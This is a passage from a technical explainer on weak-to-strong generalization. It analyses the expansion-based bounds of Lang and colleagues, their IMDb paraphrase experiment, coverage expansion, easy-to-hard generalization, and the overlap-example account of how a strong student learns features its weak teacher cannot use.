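A richer student class can fit the labels more closely, which lowers $D$, but it can also separate paraphrases more easily, which lowers $c$. These changes have opposite effects on the bound, and the theory does not determine which effect is larger. Lang and colleagues note that in practice the best choice of class varies by task.

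Longer training may have a similar effect to a richer class. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh et al.) analyses gradient descent for a strong network that learns from a weak network's labels. When data are abundant, the student corrects labels early in training, but further training can make it worse. In terms of expansion, the student presumably treats paraphrases alike at first and later learns to distinguish the ones its teacher labels differently. Nobody appears to have checked this by measuring $c$ during training.

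### How to estimate expansion

For one student, the ratio is $P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid B)/P(U \mid G)$, where $U$ is the set of correctly labelled inputs that the student gets right and is robust at. The expansion $c$ is the lowest such ratio over all students in $\mathcal{F}$ whose $U$ is larger than $q$. We can estimate the denominator by counting. The numerator is harder to estimate, because a sample of a few thousand reviews will contain hardly any pairs of paraphrases, even if the population contains many.

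Lang and colleagues solve this by constructing the neighbours. For each wrongly labelled review, they generate a paraphrase that the rule labels correctly and check whether it belongs to $U$. The review may have other neighbours in $U$, so the result is a lower bound on the numerator. If we leave robustness aside, the estimate for one student is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\text{accuracy on the paraphrases of wrongly labelled reviews}}{\text{accuracy on correctly labelled reviews}}.$$

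An estimate from a sample could be too optimistic, but the paper proves that it exceeds the population value by at most about $\sqrt{V/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $n$ is the number of wrongly labelled examples and $V$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the student is. Finding the student with the lowest ratio is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues train five students on different random samples, each with 80% of the labelled reviews, and take the lowest of the five ratios.

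### The test on film reviews

The experiment uses the IMDb collection, which has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them favourable. The rule labels a review favourable if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and unfavourable if "horrible" occurs more often. It gives no label when the counts are equal, as they are for 94% of the reviews. The student is a linear classifier on fixed SentenceBERT features.

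To construct a neighbour, a paraphrase model first rewrites the review without either word. GPT-4 then rewrites that version with the word that makes the rule correct, so "an incredible burden" becomes "a horrible burden". A classifier trained on correct labels discards paraphrases whose sentiment seems to have changed.

| | Unfavourable reviews (label 0) | Favourable reviews (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
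| Teacher's error, $\alpha$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, $c$ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the weak labels, $D$ | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound from Theorem 4.1 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Bound from the tighter version | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The paper reports only the tighter bounds. We calculated the others by putting its figures into Theorem 4.1, for example 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.848) = 0.09. For unfavourable reviews, both bounds are below the teacher's error, so the theory predicts that the student corrects the labels, and the student did correct them. For favourable reviews, both bounds are above the teacher's error, so the theory does not guarantee any correction, and the student was slightly worse than the rule.

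The second result is weaker than it looks, because a bound above the teacher's error does not rule out an improvement and the table gives the worst of five training runs. On average, the student was right on 69.1% of the labelled favourable reviews, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, compared with 67.1% for the rule. The student seems to have reliably corrected the labels on the unfavourable reviews and made no clear difference on the favourable ones.

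The worst run's error of 0.04 is also slightly inconsistent with the paper's averages, which put the student's accuracy on unfavourable reviews at 95.5%, an error of 0.045. The worst run cannot have a lower error than the average, so either the two figures come from different samples or one of them is slightly off. The worst run's error may even be just above the bound of 0.05, though still far below the teacher's 0.11.

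Across both kinds of review, the rule was right on about 82% of the reviews it labelled and the student on about 87%. Another student, which represented reviews only by their words, copied every mistake the rule made and so scored exactly the same as the rule on each kind, 89.5% and 67.1%.

The measured expansion also suggests why the results differ between the two kinds of review. If the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled favourable reviews, an expansion of 0.497 means it is right on only about 45% of the paraphrases. The paraphrases contain "incredible" instead of "horrible", so the misleading word cannot be the only cause of the errors. Favourable reviews that use "horrible" probably also differ from other favourable reviews in ways that make them harder to classify, such as a more mixed verdict.

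### How much the test supports the theory

Lang and colleagues left the penalty for inputs at which the student is not robust out of their computed bounds, because they wanted to show the effect of expansion. In the tighter version, the bound for unfavourable reviews would rise from 0.05 to the teacher's 0.11 if the student were not robust at about 26% of them. In Theorem 4.1, about 7% would be enough. Either figure seems plausible, because the student counts as not robust at an input if even one possible paraphrase changes its answer. For favourable reviews, the second condition of Theorem 4.1 allows a combined share of 0.2905 for disagreement and non-robust inputs, and disagreement alone accounts for 0.29.

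The sample is also small, because the rule mislabels only about 100 unfavourable reviews in each half of the dataset. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT's 768 features has a VC dimension of up to 769, so at this sample size the theorem gives no meaningful guarantee that the estimate carries over to the population. With the constants in the formal theorem, even a million mislabelled reviews would not be enough. The theorem therefore does not establish the estimate of 0.848, though it may well be accurate.

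The search over only five students is a lesser problem. The lowest of five ratios can be higher than the true minimum, which would make the bound too optimistic for students in general. But the proof uses only the set that belongs to the student in question, so for any one student we could measure that student's ratio and ignore the rest. This requires knowing which inputs the student gets right, which is enough to compute the student's error directly. Lang and colleagues accept this because they wanted to test whether the conditions hold in real data and whether the bounds track real gains, not to provide a method for choosing students.

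The choice of neighbourhood affects the result most. If each input is its own only neighbour, every student is fully robust and $c$ is 0. If all inputs with the same true label are neighbours, $c$ is 1, but a student is robust only if it gives them all the same answer. A useful neighbourhood lies between these extremes, and the theory does not specify which one to use. A low $c$ is therefore evidence only against the neighbourhood used to compute it, and another might still explain the gain.

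Paraphrases suit this teacher unusually well because swapping one word changes the rule's label but not the review's meaning. Wrongly labelled reviews therefore have many correctly labelled paraphrases. A small language model that mislabels a science question probably mislabels most paraphrases of it too, so its wrong labels would have few correctly labelled neighbours and the measured expansion would be low. To explain the gains that Burns and colleagues found with such teachers, we would probably need neighbourhoods based on the student's features, which group different questions together. The film-review test used one dataset, one rule and one kind of student, so it doesn't show whether those neighbourhoods expand.

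### Students that are robust only on average

Lang and colleagues relax the requirement that no paraphrase changes the student's answer. They call a student $\eta$-robust at $x$ if $r(f, x) \le \eta$, meaning that it labels at most a share $\eta$ of the neighbours differently from $x$. This is easier to guarantee, because if a random input and a random neighbour of it get different labels with probability $\gamma$, the student fails to be $\eta$-robust at no more than a share $\gamma/\eta$ of the inputs.

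The guarantee can still be weak. With $\gamma$ at 2% and $\eta$ at 10%, up to 20% of the inputs may fail. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, Theorem 4.1 multiplies the share of failing inputs by 2/3, which adds up to about 13 points to the bound.

The relaxed student could also spend its allowance on exactly the neighbours that the teacher mislabels. To prevent this, the theorem needs a stronger property, robust expansion. Give each pair of neighbours a weight equal to the product of their probabilities. For a set $U$, remove connections worth up to a share $\eta$ of its total weight, choosing them so that $U$ reaches as little of $B$ as possible. What it still reaches is its $\eta$-robust neighbourhood in $B$:

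$$P_{1-\eta}(U, B) = \min_V \big\{P(V \mid B) : w(V, U) \ge (1-\eta)\,w(\mathcal{N}(U), U)\big\}.$$

Robust expansion requires this quantity to exceed $c\,P(U \mid G)$. Both versions of the theorem then hold with $\eta$-robustness in place of full robustness.

In the ten-cell example with evenly spread errors, every correctly labelled input has 20% of its neighbours in $B$. A tolerance of 10% lets us remove half of these connections, which lowers $c$ from 1 to 0.5. A tolerance of 20% lets us remove them all, so $c$ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee. It should not give one, because a student that copies all the teacher's mistakes still gives each correctly labelled input the same label as 80% of its neighbours, and so is $\eta$-robust at all of these inputs. The tolerance therefore has to be smaller than the share of neighbours that the teacher gets wrong.

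This is a problem for the film reviews, where the unfavourable reviews that the rule mislabels are only about 0.4% of the collection. Most paraphrases of a review probably contain neither of the two words, or keep the one that was there. If so, few connections would lead from correctly labelled reviews to wrongly labelled ones, and a tolerance of even a few percent could remove them all. The experiment measured ordinary expansion, which counts every connection, no matter how rare. Its figures therefore support the strict theorem, which requires full robustness, but the relaxed theorem remains untested.

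### The earlier result for self-training

Wei, Shen and colleagues had used expansion in 2020 to explain self-training, in which a model learns from labels that an earlier model produced. In their theorem, the labels must be wrong for less than a third of each class, and sets of wrongly labelled inputs must have neighbourhoods at least $c$ times their own size, with $c$ above 3. The student must minimize a loss that combines disagreement with the labels and a penalty for treating neighbours differently. Its error is then at most

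$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\alpha + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the share of inputs that have a neighbour with a different true label. With $c$ at 5 and $\mu$ at 0, the student makes at most half as many errors as its labels contain. At $c = 3$, the guaranteed gain disappears.

Lang and colleagues present their theorem as an improvement on Wei and colleagues' theory in several respects. Wei and colleagues' loss contains $c$, so we need to know the expansion to train the student. In Theorem 4.1, $c$ appears only in the bound. The theories also follow the connections between neighbours in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues start from inputs that the student and the teacher both get wrong and look for correctly labelled neighbours, while Lang and colleagues start from inputs that both get right and look for wrongly labelled neighbours.

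Lang and colleagues restated the older result with their own definition of expansion to compare it with their theorem. In that form, the older result requires $c$ to be above $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, while theirs requires only a positive $c$. On the film reviews, the older condition holds for unfavourable reviews, where the measured $c$ is 0.17 and the threshold is 0.12, but fails for favourable ones, where $c$ is 0.32 and the threshold is 0.49. The newer theorem covers both, but its bound for favourable reviews is above the teacher's error, so neither theory guarantees a gain on them in this test. The newer theorem's main advantage is that it still gives a bound when the student fits the weak labels imperfectly. A lack of robustness also loosens its bound less than the older one, as long as the teacher's error is below a third.

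### Later checks and extensions

In a later microscopy test, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) trains a network to outline cell nuclei in brain images using automatically generated labels. It measures neighbours in feature space and applies a bound of the same form, including the term for robustness. The network's error was 0.17, lower than that of its labels and within the bound of 0.32. The paper describes the error and the bound as reasonably close, but the bound is almost twice the error, so a much worse network would also have satisfied it.

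*DC-W2S* (2026) trains a model to judge individual steps of biological reasoning, using labels combined from several weak sources. Because the combined labels come with probabilities, the paper replaces the fixed sets of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples with a "soft" version of robust expansion, in which the noise level is the average probability that a label is wrong. This version assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that steps labelled with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Lang and colleagues' theorem does not make this assumption.

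Neither theorem explains why a dataset should expand. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) proposes that expansion comes from overlap examples, which are inputs that contain both an easy feature that the teacher can use and a hard one that only the student can.

The theory is also limited to classification, where each input has one correct label. Lang and colleagues leave extending it to reward modelling for future work. Reward models compare pairs of replies, and naive fine-tuning recovered the least performance on that task in 2023.

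## Performance on inputs the teacher did not label

The film-review rule gives no label to 94% of the reviews. A student trained on the remaining 6% can still classify most of the unlabelled ones correctly. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion, and they analyse it separately from pseudolabel correction because the two do not always occur together.

In most weak-to-strong experiments the teacher labels every training input. Some inputs have no label if someone discards the labels the teacher is unsure about, which is common practice when a language model does the labelling.

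### Why noise models do not cover missing labels

A noise model gives the probability of each observed label at an input. Where the teacher gives no label, it has nothing to describe.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. If a survey reaches too few rural voters, they can give each rural answer more weight, but they need at least some rural answers to do this. The film-review rule labels a given review either always or never, so the labelled set contains no examples of the unlabelled reviews to give more weight to.

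Without a further assumption linking the labelled and unlabelled reviews, we can guarantee nothing better than a coin toss on the unlabelled ones. At 6% coverage, that alone would produce an error of 47% over the whole collection. The older bounds are looser still. The theorem by Fu and colleagues that Lang and colleagues criticise adds the whole unlabelled share to the bound, as if the student got every one of these reviews wrong, so the bound is above 94%. The self-training theorem of Wei and colleagues does not apply at this coverage, because it allows mistakes on less than a third of each class and we have to count every missing label as a mistake. The teacher would therefore have to label more than two thirds of the inputs.

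### Two students of the same rule

The student that counts words and the student built on SentenceBERT differ far more on reviews that the rule did not label than on those it did. The table shows their accuracy on the unlabelled reviews, and on the whole test set after training on weak or correct labels.

| Student | Unlabelled, unfavourable | Unlabelled, favourable | All reviews, weak labels | All reviews, correct labels |
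|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.1% | 84.9% |
| SentenceBERT | 85.8% | 74.9% | 81.8% | 89.4% |

The word-counting student learned only the two words. On a review with neither word, its weights add up to a constant, so it labels every such review "unfavourable", presumably because the rule labels more reviews unfavourable than favourable. The same kind of student reaches 84.9% with correct labels, so the word counts themselves are not the problem. Other words such as "dull" or "moving" would have helped, but the student could fit the weak labels perfectly without them.

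SentenceBERT's features do not cleanly isolate the two words, so the classifier has to fit the weak labels using features that reflect a review's general sentiment. These features also apply to reviews without the two words.

We can compare label correction with coverage expansion by filling in the teacher's missing answers with coin tosses. The teacher is then right on about 52% of all reviews, and the SentenceBERT student has a PGR of 0.80. The student is about five points more accurate than the rule on the labelled reviews, but these are only 6% of the total, so correcting wrong labels adds about 0.3 points to overall accuracy. The other 30 points or so of the student's gain over the teacher come from coverage expansion.

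### Theorem 4.2

Consider the favourable reviews again, with $G$ and $B$ as before and $T$ the ones that the teacher does not label. The student's answers split $T$ into mistakes and correct answers. Leaving aside inputs at which the student is not robust, Lang and colleagues require two kinds of expansion:

- any set of mistakes that makes up a share $u > q$ of $T$ has neighbours that make up more than a share $cu$ of $G$
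- any set of correct answers that makes up a share $v > q$ of $T$ has neighbours that make up more than a share $cv$ of $B$

They also require the student to fit the weak labels reasonably well. Its disagreement with them, $D$, plus the share of $T$ at which it is not robust must be below $c(1 - q - \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate on the labelled inputs. Then the student's error on the unlabelled inputs is at most

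$$\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)P(f \text{ is not robust at } x \mid T) + \max\left(q,\ \frac{D - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right).$$

The last fraction comes from counting disagreements between the weak labels and a student that is robust everywhere and wrong on a share $u$ of $T$.

1. Its mistakes have neighbours in $G$, to which it gives the same wrong answer. The teacher was right there, so these are disagreements, and they make up at least $c(1-\alpha)u$ of the labelled inputs.
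2. Its correct answers have neighbours in $B$, to which it gives the same right answer. The teacher was wrong there, so these are disagreements too, and they make up at least $c\alpha(1-u)$.
3. The two groups do not overlap, so $D \ge c(1-\alpha)u + c\alpha(1-u) = c\alpha + c(1-2\alpha)u$.

Solving for $u$ gives the fraction in the bound. Even a student with no errors on $T$ must disagree with a share $c\alpha$ of the labels, so the bound subtracts $c\alpha$ from $D$. Errors on $T$ raise the disagreement at a rate of $c(1-2\alpha)$. A student that makes many errors on unlabelled inputs therefore cannot fit the labelled ones well.

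The other terms allow for exceptions. The $q$ is there because sets no larger than $q$ need not expand, so the student could be wrong on that many inputs without any sign of it in the labels. The first term treats the student as wrong on every input where it is not robust, and adds a small penalty, because such inputs do not guarantee any disagreement. The fit condition excludes a student that is wrong on nearly all of $T$, because the set of inputs it gets right might be too small to expand.

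Suppose the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, $c$ is 0.9, $q$ is negligible and the student disagrees with 25% of the labels. A fully robust student has an error of at most (0.25 − 0.18)/0.54, or 13%, on the unlabelled inputs. If the student is not robust at 5% of these inputs, the bound rises to about 20%.

The proof uses neighbours in $B$ to show that part of the student's disagreement is with wrong labels, and so is not a sign of mistakes on $T$. These neighbours do not help the student itself. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that requires only neighbours in $G$, but there the fraction is $D/(c(1-\alpha))$, which can be much larger.

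The theorem also accounts for the word-counting student. Adding "incredible" to an unlabelled review changes this student's answer. If neighbours are paraphrases, the student is not robust at most of the unlabelled reviews, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

### Missing labels in the student's cells

The teacher may leave an input unlabelled for a fixed reason, but the omission can look random to a student that does not distinguish that input from labelled ones. If every cell of inputs that the student treats alike contains some labelled inputs, the labelled and unlabelled groups overlap in the student's features even though they share no inputs. The student then gives each unlabelled input the majority label among the labelled inputs in its cell.

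If unlabelled inputs are spread evenly over the ten cells, each with 18 wrong labels out of 90, the student gets them all right because every cell's majority label is right. If the teacher instead labels nothing in two of the cells, the student's answers there depend only on its default, and it may be wrong on 20% of the unlabelled inputs. A set made up of these two cells has no labelled neighbours, so the theorem applies only if $q$ is at least 0.2, and the bound is then at least 20%.

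Uneven proportions can also raise the student's error rate. If the teacher mislabels one cell completely, the student makes errors on 10% of the labelled inputs. If half of the unlabelled inputs fall into that cell, the student's error rate on unlabelled inputs is 50%. The student's mistakes have no correctly labelled neighbours, so $c$ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Co-training and domain adaptation

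In Blum and Mitchell's co-training setting, the proportions are perfectly regular. Their example task is classifying web pages, where one classifier sees the words on the page and the other sees the words in links that point to it. These two parts are independent given the true label, so within a class, the student's part gives no information about whether the teacher labelled the page or got it right. Pages of one class therefore look the same to the student on average, whether they are in $G$, $B$ or $T$.

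Here $c$ is 1, $q$ is 0 and the student is fully robust, so the bound becomes $(D-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$, the same as on labelled inputs. This is Blum and Mitchell's result. Lang and colleagues extend it to parts that are not independent, to small sets that do not expand and to students that are not fully robust.

Domain adaptation, the study of training on one distribution and testing on another, deals with a similar problem. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues proposed a distance between distributions that applies even if they have no inputs in common. For each pair of classifiers in a set, we compare how often the two disagree on each distribution, and the distance depends on the largest difference. If the distance is small, no classifier in the set can make mistakes that are common in the test distribution but rare in the training distribution. Expansion from $T$ to $G$ likewise rules out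 mistakes that are common among unlabelled inputs but do not appear among labelled ones. Theorem 4.2 also accounts for the teacher's wrong labels, which the distance does not measure.

### Measured values on film reviews

To estimate both kinds of expansion, Lang and colleagues needed only the first step of their paraphrasing, which removes the rule's two words and so turns a labelled review into an unlabelled neighbour. They then compared the student's error rate on paraphrases of correctly labelled reviews with its error rate on unlabelled reviews. For the wrongly labelled reviews, they compared accuracies in the same way. Their bounds use a version of the theorem with a separate expansion for each, $c_G$ and $c_B$, in which the fraction becomes

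$$\frac{D - c_B\alpha}{c_G - (c_G + c_B)\alpha}.$$

| Unlabelled reviews | Unfavourable | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labelled reviews, $c_G$ | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to wrongly labelled reviews, $c_B$ | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Bound without the condition on wrongly labelled reviews | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 0.16 | 0.29 |

We calculated the second bound from the paper's figures; the paper gives the other two. Both of the paper's bounds hold and are well below the 50% error rate of random guessing. Without the condition on wrongly labelled reviews, neither would be below 50%.

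The bound for favourable reviews is the stronger evidence because it is close to the actual error and should still hold under small changes in the inputs. As in the test of pseudolabel correction, the paper omits the term for inputs at which the student is not robust. Under the tightest version of the proof's argument, this bound would reach 0.5 if the student were not robust at about 11% of the unlabelled favourable reviews.

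For unfavourable reviews, the bound is sensitive to small errors because $c_G$ is so low. With the paper's rounded figures, the formula gives 0.35, but it would give 0.64 if the student's disagreement with the weak labels were 0.13 instead of 0.12. A sampling error of that size is likely because the sample contains only about 1,000 labelled unfavourable reviews. The fit condition is a bigger obstacle. It requires $D$ plus the non-robust share to be below 0.16 × 0.89 = 0.142, so some paraphrase can change the student's answer on only about 2% of reviews. A real classifier probably exceeds that. The student's error of 0.16 shows that it does generalize to these reviews, but the theorem does not explain why.

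We can also infer from the low value of $c_G$ that the rule labels the clear cases and that many of the unlabelled reviews are less clear. If the student errs on 15% of the unlabelled unfavourable reviews, an expansion of 0.16 means that it errs on only about 2% of the paraphrases of correctly labelled ones. Reviews that contained "horrible" are still easy to recognize as unfavourable when they are paraphrased without the word.

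### Easy training examples and hard test questions

The same thing should happen with any teacher that labels only what it finds easy. Burns and colleagues tested this by training on easy examples with correct labels and testing on hard ones. They call this easy-to-hard generalization and note that it is a problem of covariate shift, a difference between the training and test inputs, whereas their main experiments are closer to learning from noisy labels.

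Each of their chess puzzles has an Elo rating based on how often human players of known strength solve it. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, usually 50,000 puzzles, and counted puzzles rated 2000 or more as hard. Even models trained on the easiest puzzles beat the zero-shot baseline (the same model without fine-tuning) on the test set as a whole. The gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, which were harder than any in the training data. But on the hard puzzles, the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse.

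In terms of expansion, a puzzle rated 1500 presumably has similar puzzles among the easy ones, while a puzzle rated 2000 has few. Nobody measured this, and the ratings are imperfect because they describe how hard the whole sequence of moves is for people, while the models had to find only the first move. The baseline was also strong, because the pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher.

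For text tasks, the same team rated each question's difficulty by the smallest model that, like every larger model, could reliably answer it. With correct labels and a fixed number of training examples, accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder questions into the training set, so leaving out hard examples can lower accuracy even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Large models trained only on easy questions still often did well. When GPT-4 ranked the questions instead, students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% generalized very well, but the researchers warn that noisy rankings may have let hard questions into the easy set.

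That warning may apply to much of the literature. Hase and colleagues (2024) reported that training on easy data often works about as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalization when they defined difficulty by what language models get wrong. They estimated difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of models, using a standard method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to $1/(1 + e^{-(\theta-\beta)})$. These difficulties agreed poorly with human measures. For example, their correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

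They then sorted each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group with correct answers and tested it on the other nine. Gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than zero-shot. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with easy ones. The pattern was similar across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

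The training sets in this test may be too small to show what a model could learn from easy examples. Each was a tenth of a benchmark, which ranged from about 76 questions to about 1,200. Kordi and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and the training method seems to matter a lot.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 low-complexity task instances. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on harder instances. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each problem several times and training favours the attempts that score above average, worked best. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to spot violations of simple coding rules, then tested them on harder, hand-selected rules. Training on comparisons between better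 and worse answers clearly improved how well the models found violations of the harder rules, whereas supervised fine-tuning mainly taught them the output format.

A possible explanation is that a model trained to reproduce answers to easy questions also learns what such answers look like, for example that they are short, while a model trained on its own attempts strengthens methods it already has, some of which work on harder questions. These studies did not test this explanation directly, and the theory of coverage expansion distinguishes between training methods only by the students they produce.

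Even where easy examples help, hard ones can help much more. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) varied the share of hard examples in a translation system's training data while keeping the amount of data fixed. The system used the required terms correctly 78.7% of the time with no hard examples and 89.9% with only hard ones. Making a quarter of the examples hard produced 71% of this gain. The gain was largest, at 15.7 points, for translation into Russian, which had no examples in the terminology data. Hard examples thus helped most on the inputs furthest from the training data, which is a disadvantage for a teacher that can label only easy ones.

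Training on harder examples does not always produce a better student. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student on answers the student writes itself. Students trained only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than students trained on a mixture.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A teacher may also label inputs unlike those it learned from. Jeon and colleagues trained a teacher on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. The student trained and was tested on the same kind of corrupted image. On 11 of the 19 kinds, it was less accurate than its teacher. The theory of coverage expansion does not apply to this failure, since the student had labels for the kind of image it was tested on. The likely cause is the structure of the teacher's errors,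 which may have become more systematic on unfamiliar images.

Such a teacher could leave unfamiliar inputs unlabeled. That would replace wrong labels with missing ones, so the student would need coverage expansion instead of pseudolabel correction. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried a similar approach in mathematics. Their teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 4.3% of problems from AIME, a difficult American competition. It answered problems from another collection, and a separate network discarded the answers that seemed unreliable. About 69% of the remaining answers were correct.

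The larger student, Qwen3-4B, solved 10.9% of the AIME problems before training, 22.0% after reinforcement learning on the filtered answers, and 22.9% after training on correct answers. Even without the unreliable answers, the student improved on problems that its teacher almost never solved. But a student trained on unfiltered answers reached 19.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on filtering.

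## Learning hard features from examples the teacher gets right

Expansion explains how a student can overrule a wrong label, but a student can also use correct labels to learn things its teacher doesn't know. Suppose a teacher judges film reviews only by blunt words such as "terrible". It correctly labels a review unfavourable because the review calls the film terrible, and the same review also mentions that the writer checked the time every ten minutes. A student trained on this label can learn that checking the time is a bad sign too. It can then classify a review that mentions checking the time but contains no blunt word, where the teacher would have to guess.

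Shin, Cooper and Sala build a general account on such cases in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. In their terms, "terrible" is an easy feature, which both models can use, and checking the time is a hard feature, which only the student can use. A review that contains both is an overlap example.

### Where the hard features come from

The account splits each input into an easy part and a hard part, either of which can be empty. Besides overlap examples, there are then easy-only and hard-only inputs. Shin and colleagues assume that:

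- the teacher ignores the hard part, so it would give the same label if we erased it
- the teacher's error rate $\varepsilon_1$ on inputs with an easy feature is much lower than its error rate $\varepsilon_2$ on inputs without one
- the student can learn both kinds of feature.

Most wrong labels therefore fall on hard-only inputs, which makes the labels on these inputs a poor source for learning hard features. Easy-only inputs contain no hard features. So the student's progress on hard features depends on how many overlap examples it has, however large the rest of the dataset is.

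Suppose the hard features are 100 phrases, and each phrase always points to the same verdict. Each occurs in 20 hard-only training reviews, where the teacher guesses and is right half the time. Each also occurs in some overlap reviews, where the teacher is right 90% of the time. For each phrase, the student learns the majority label among the training reviews that contain it, and picks at random if there is a tie. We then test the student on 1,000 new hard-only reviews.

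| Overlap reviews per phrase | Overlap reviews in total | Teacher's expected errors | Student's expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 200 | 500 | 365 |
| 4 | 400 | 500 | 249 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 54 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 500 | 2 |

Ten overlap reviews give the right verdict an average lead of eight votes. The 20 guesses typically favour one side by only four or five votes, so they seldom overturn that lead. Without the guesses, though, five overlap reviews per phrase would be enough to bring the student down to about 9 errors.

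Guesses cancel out, but habits don't. Suppose the teacher answers "favourable" whenever it finds no blunt word. If half of the phrases are unfavourable, it is still wrong on half of the hard-only reviews, but it now mislabels all 20 reviews for each unfavourable phrase. With $h$ hard-only and $o$ overlap examples of a feature, the right label has the expected majority only if

$$o\,(1 - 2\varepsilon_1) > h\,(2\varepsilon_2 - 1),$$

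where $\varepsilon_2$ is now the error rate for that particular feature. For the unfavourable phrases, this requires more than 25 overlap reviews each. The rule is the same as for cells, with all the reviews that contain a phrase forming one cell.

The example assumes that the student gives weight to the phrase even when the blunt word already explains the label. The word-counting student of Lang and colleagues did not, because "incredible" and "horrible" already fitted its labels perfectly. Overlap examples make it possible to learn a hard feature, but the training method determines whether the student does so.

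### A special case of expansion

Shin and colleagues derive a guarantee from the expansion theory of Lang and colleagues. They consider one true label at a time and assume that the correctly labelled overlap examples expand into the wrongly labelled hard-only ones. Let $D_h$ be the student's disagreement with the weak labels on hard-only inputs, and $d$ its disagreement on the overlap inputs that the teacher labels correctly. If the student is robust on those overlap inputs and fits the overlap labels reasonably well, its error on hard-only inputs is at most

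$$D_h + \varepsilon_2\big(1 - 2c\,(1 - d)\big).$$

The proof applies the earlier argument to these two groups to show that the student disagrees with the teacher on at least a fraction $c(1-d)$ of the wrongly labelled hard-only inputs.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 40% of hard-only inputs. The student disagrees with 40% of the labels on those inputs and with 5% of the correct labels on overlap inputs. If $c$ is 0.9, the student's error on hard-only inputs is at most 12%.

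The proportion of overlap examples does not appear in this bound, so it can matter only through how well the student learns to fit them. The theorem shows that overlap examples can correct the teacher's mistakes, but the claim that having more of them helps more rests on the informal argument and on experiments.

The same paper also proves a version for a teacher that gives hard-only inputs no label. The student's error on hard-only inputs is then at most its disagreement with the teacher on overlap inputs divided by $c(1-\varepsilon_1)$, apart from small sets that do not expand and inputs where the student is not robust. For example, if $c$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon_1$ is 5%, a student that disagrees with the teacher on 10% of overlap inputs would have an error of at most about 12%.

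### Finding overlap examples in real data

Because real inputs aren't marked as easy or hard, Shin and colleagues sort them using two heuristics: the teacher should be less confident on hard-only inputs, and overlap inputs should be more similar to hard-only inputs than easy-only inputs are.

1. Rank the inputs by the teacher's confidence and find the point where the values shift abruptly. Treat everything below it as hard-only.
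2. For each remaining input, compute its greatest similarity to any hard-only input, using the activations in a network's last layer. Find the abrupt shift in these scores, and treat everything above it as an overlap example.

The second step provably works on average in a model where each kind of input follows a Gaussian distribution, but it makes more mistakes as the noise or the number of dimensions grows.

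They tried the method on 19 text datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B as teacher and Llama 3 8B as student, training only a linear classifier on the student's features. The estimated share of overlap examples varied widely. It was 13% (663 of 5,000 training inputs) for PAWS, which asks whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, and 77% (3,850 of 5,000) for Amazon Polarity, a set of product reviews.

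For each dataset, the team built training sets of equal size in which the share of overlap examples ranged from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with this share. They distinguish three regimes. With few overlap examples or very noisy detection, the student does worse than its teacher. With a moderate number, it matches the teacher or slightly beats it. With many, it approaches the strong ceiling. The trend also appeared in many of nine tasks where the teacher combined several weak sources of labels and the student was a small neural network. It was noisier but still visible when the student was XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

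The experiments on real data have a confounder. Overlap examples replaced other examples, including the inputs on which the teacher was least confident, so raising the overlap share probably also removed wrong labels. On HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a situation continues, 2,957 of the 3,456 non-overlap inputs were in this low-confidence group. A student could improve because its labels were cleaner, without learning any hard features from the overlap examples.

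Simulations in the same paper separate the two effects. They use 20 easy and 20 hard dimensions, and the teacher's inputs have zeros in place of the hard ones. Adding overlap examples improved the student mostly on hard-only inputs. Adding easy-only examples did not help on those inputs, even though their labels are reliable. Adding hard-only examples did not help either.

The simulations also tested errors in detecting overlap examples. Mistaking hard-only inputs for overlap examples made the student need much more data. Mistaking easy-only inputs for overlap examples made little difference at lower error rates, but at rates of 30% or more the student relied too heavily on the easy features.

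### Choosing data by its overlap

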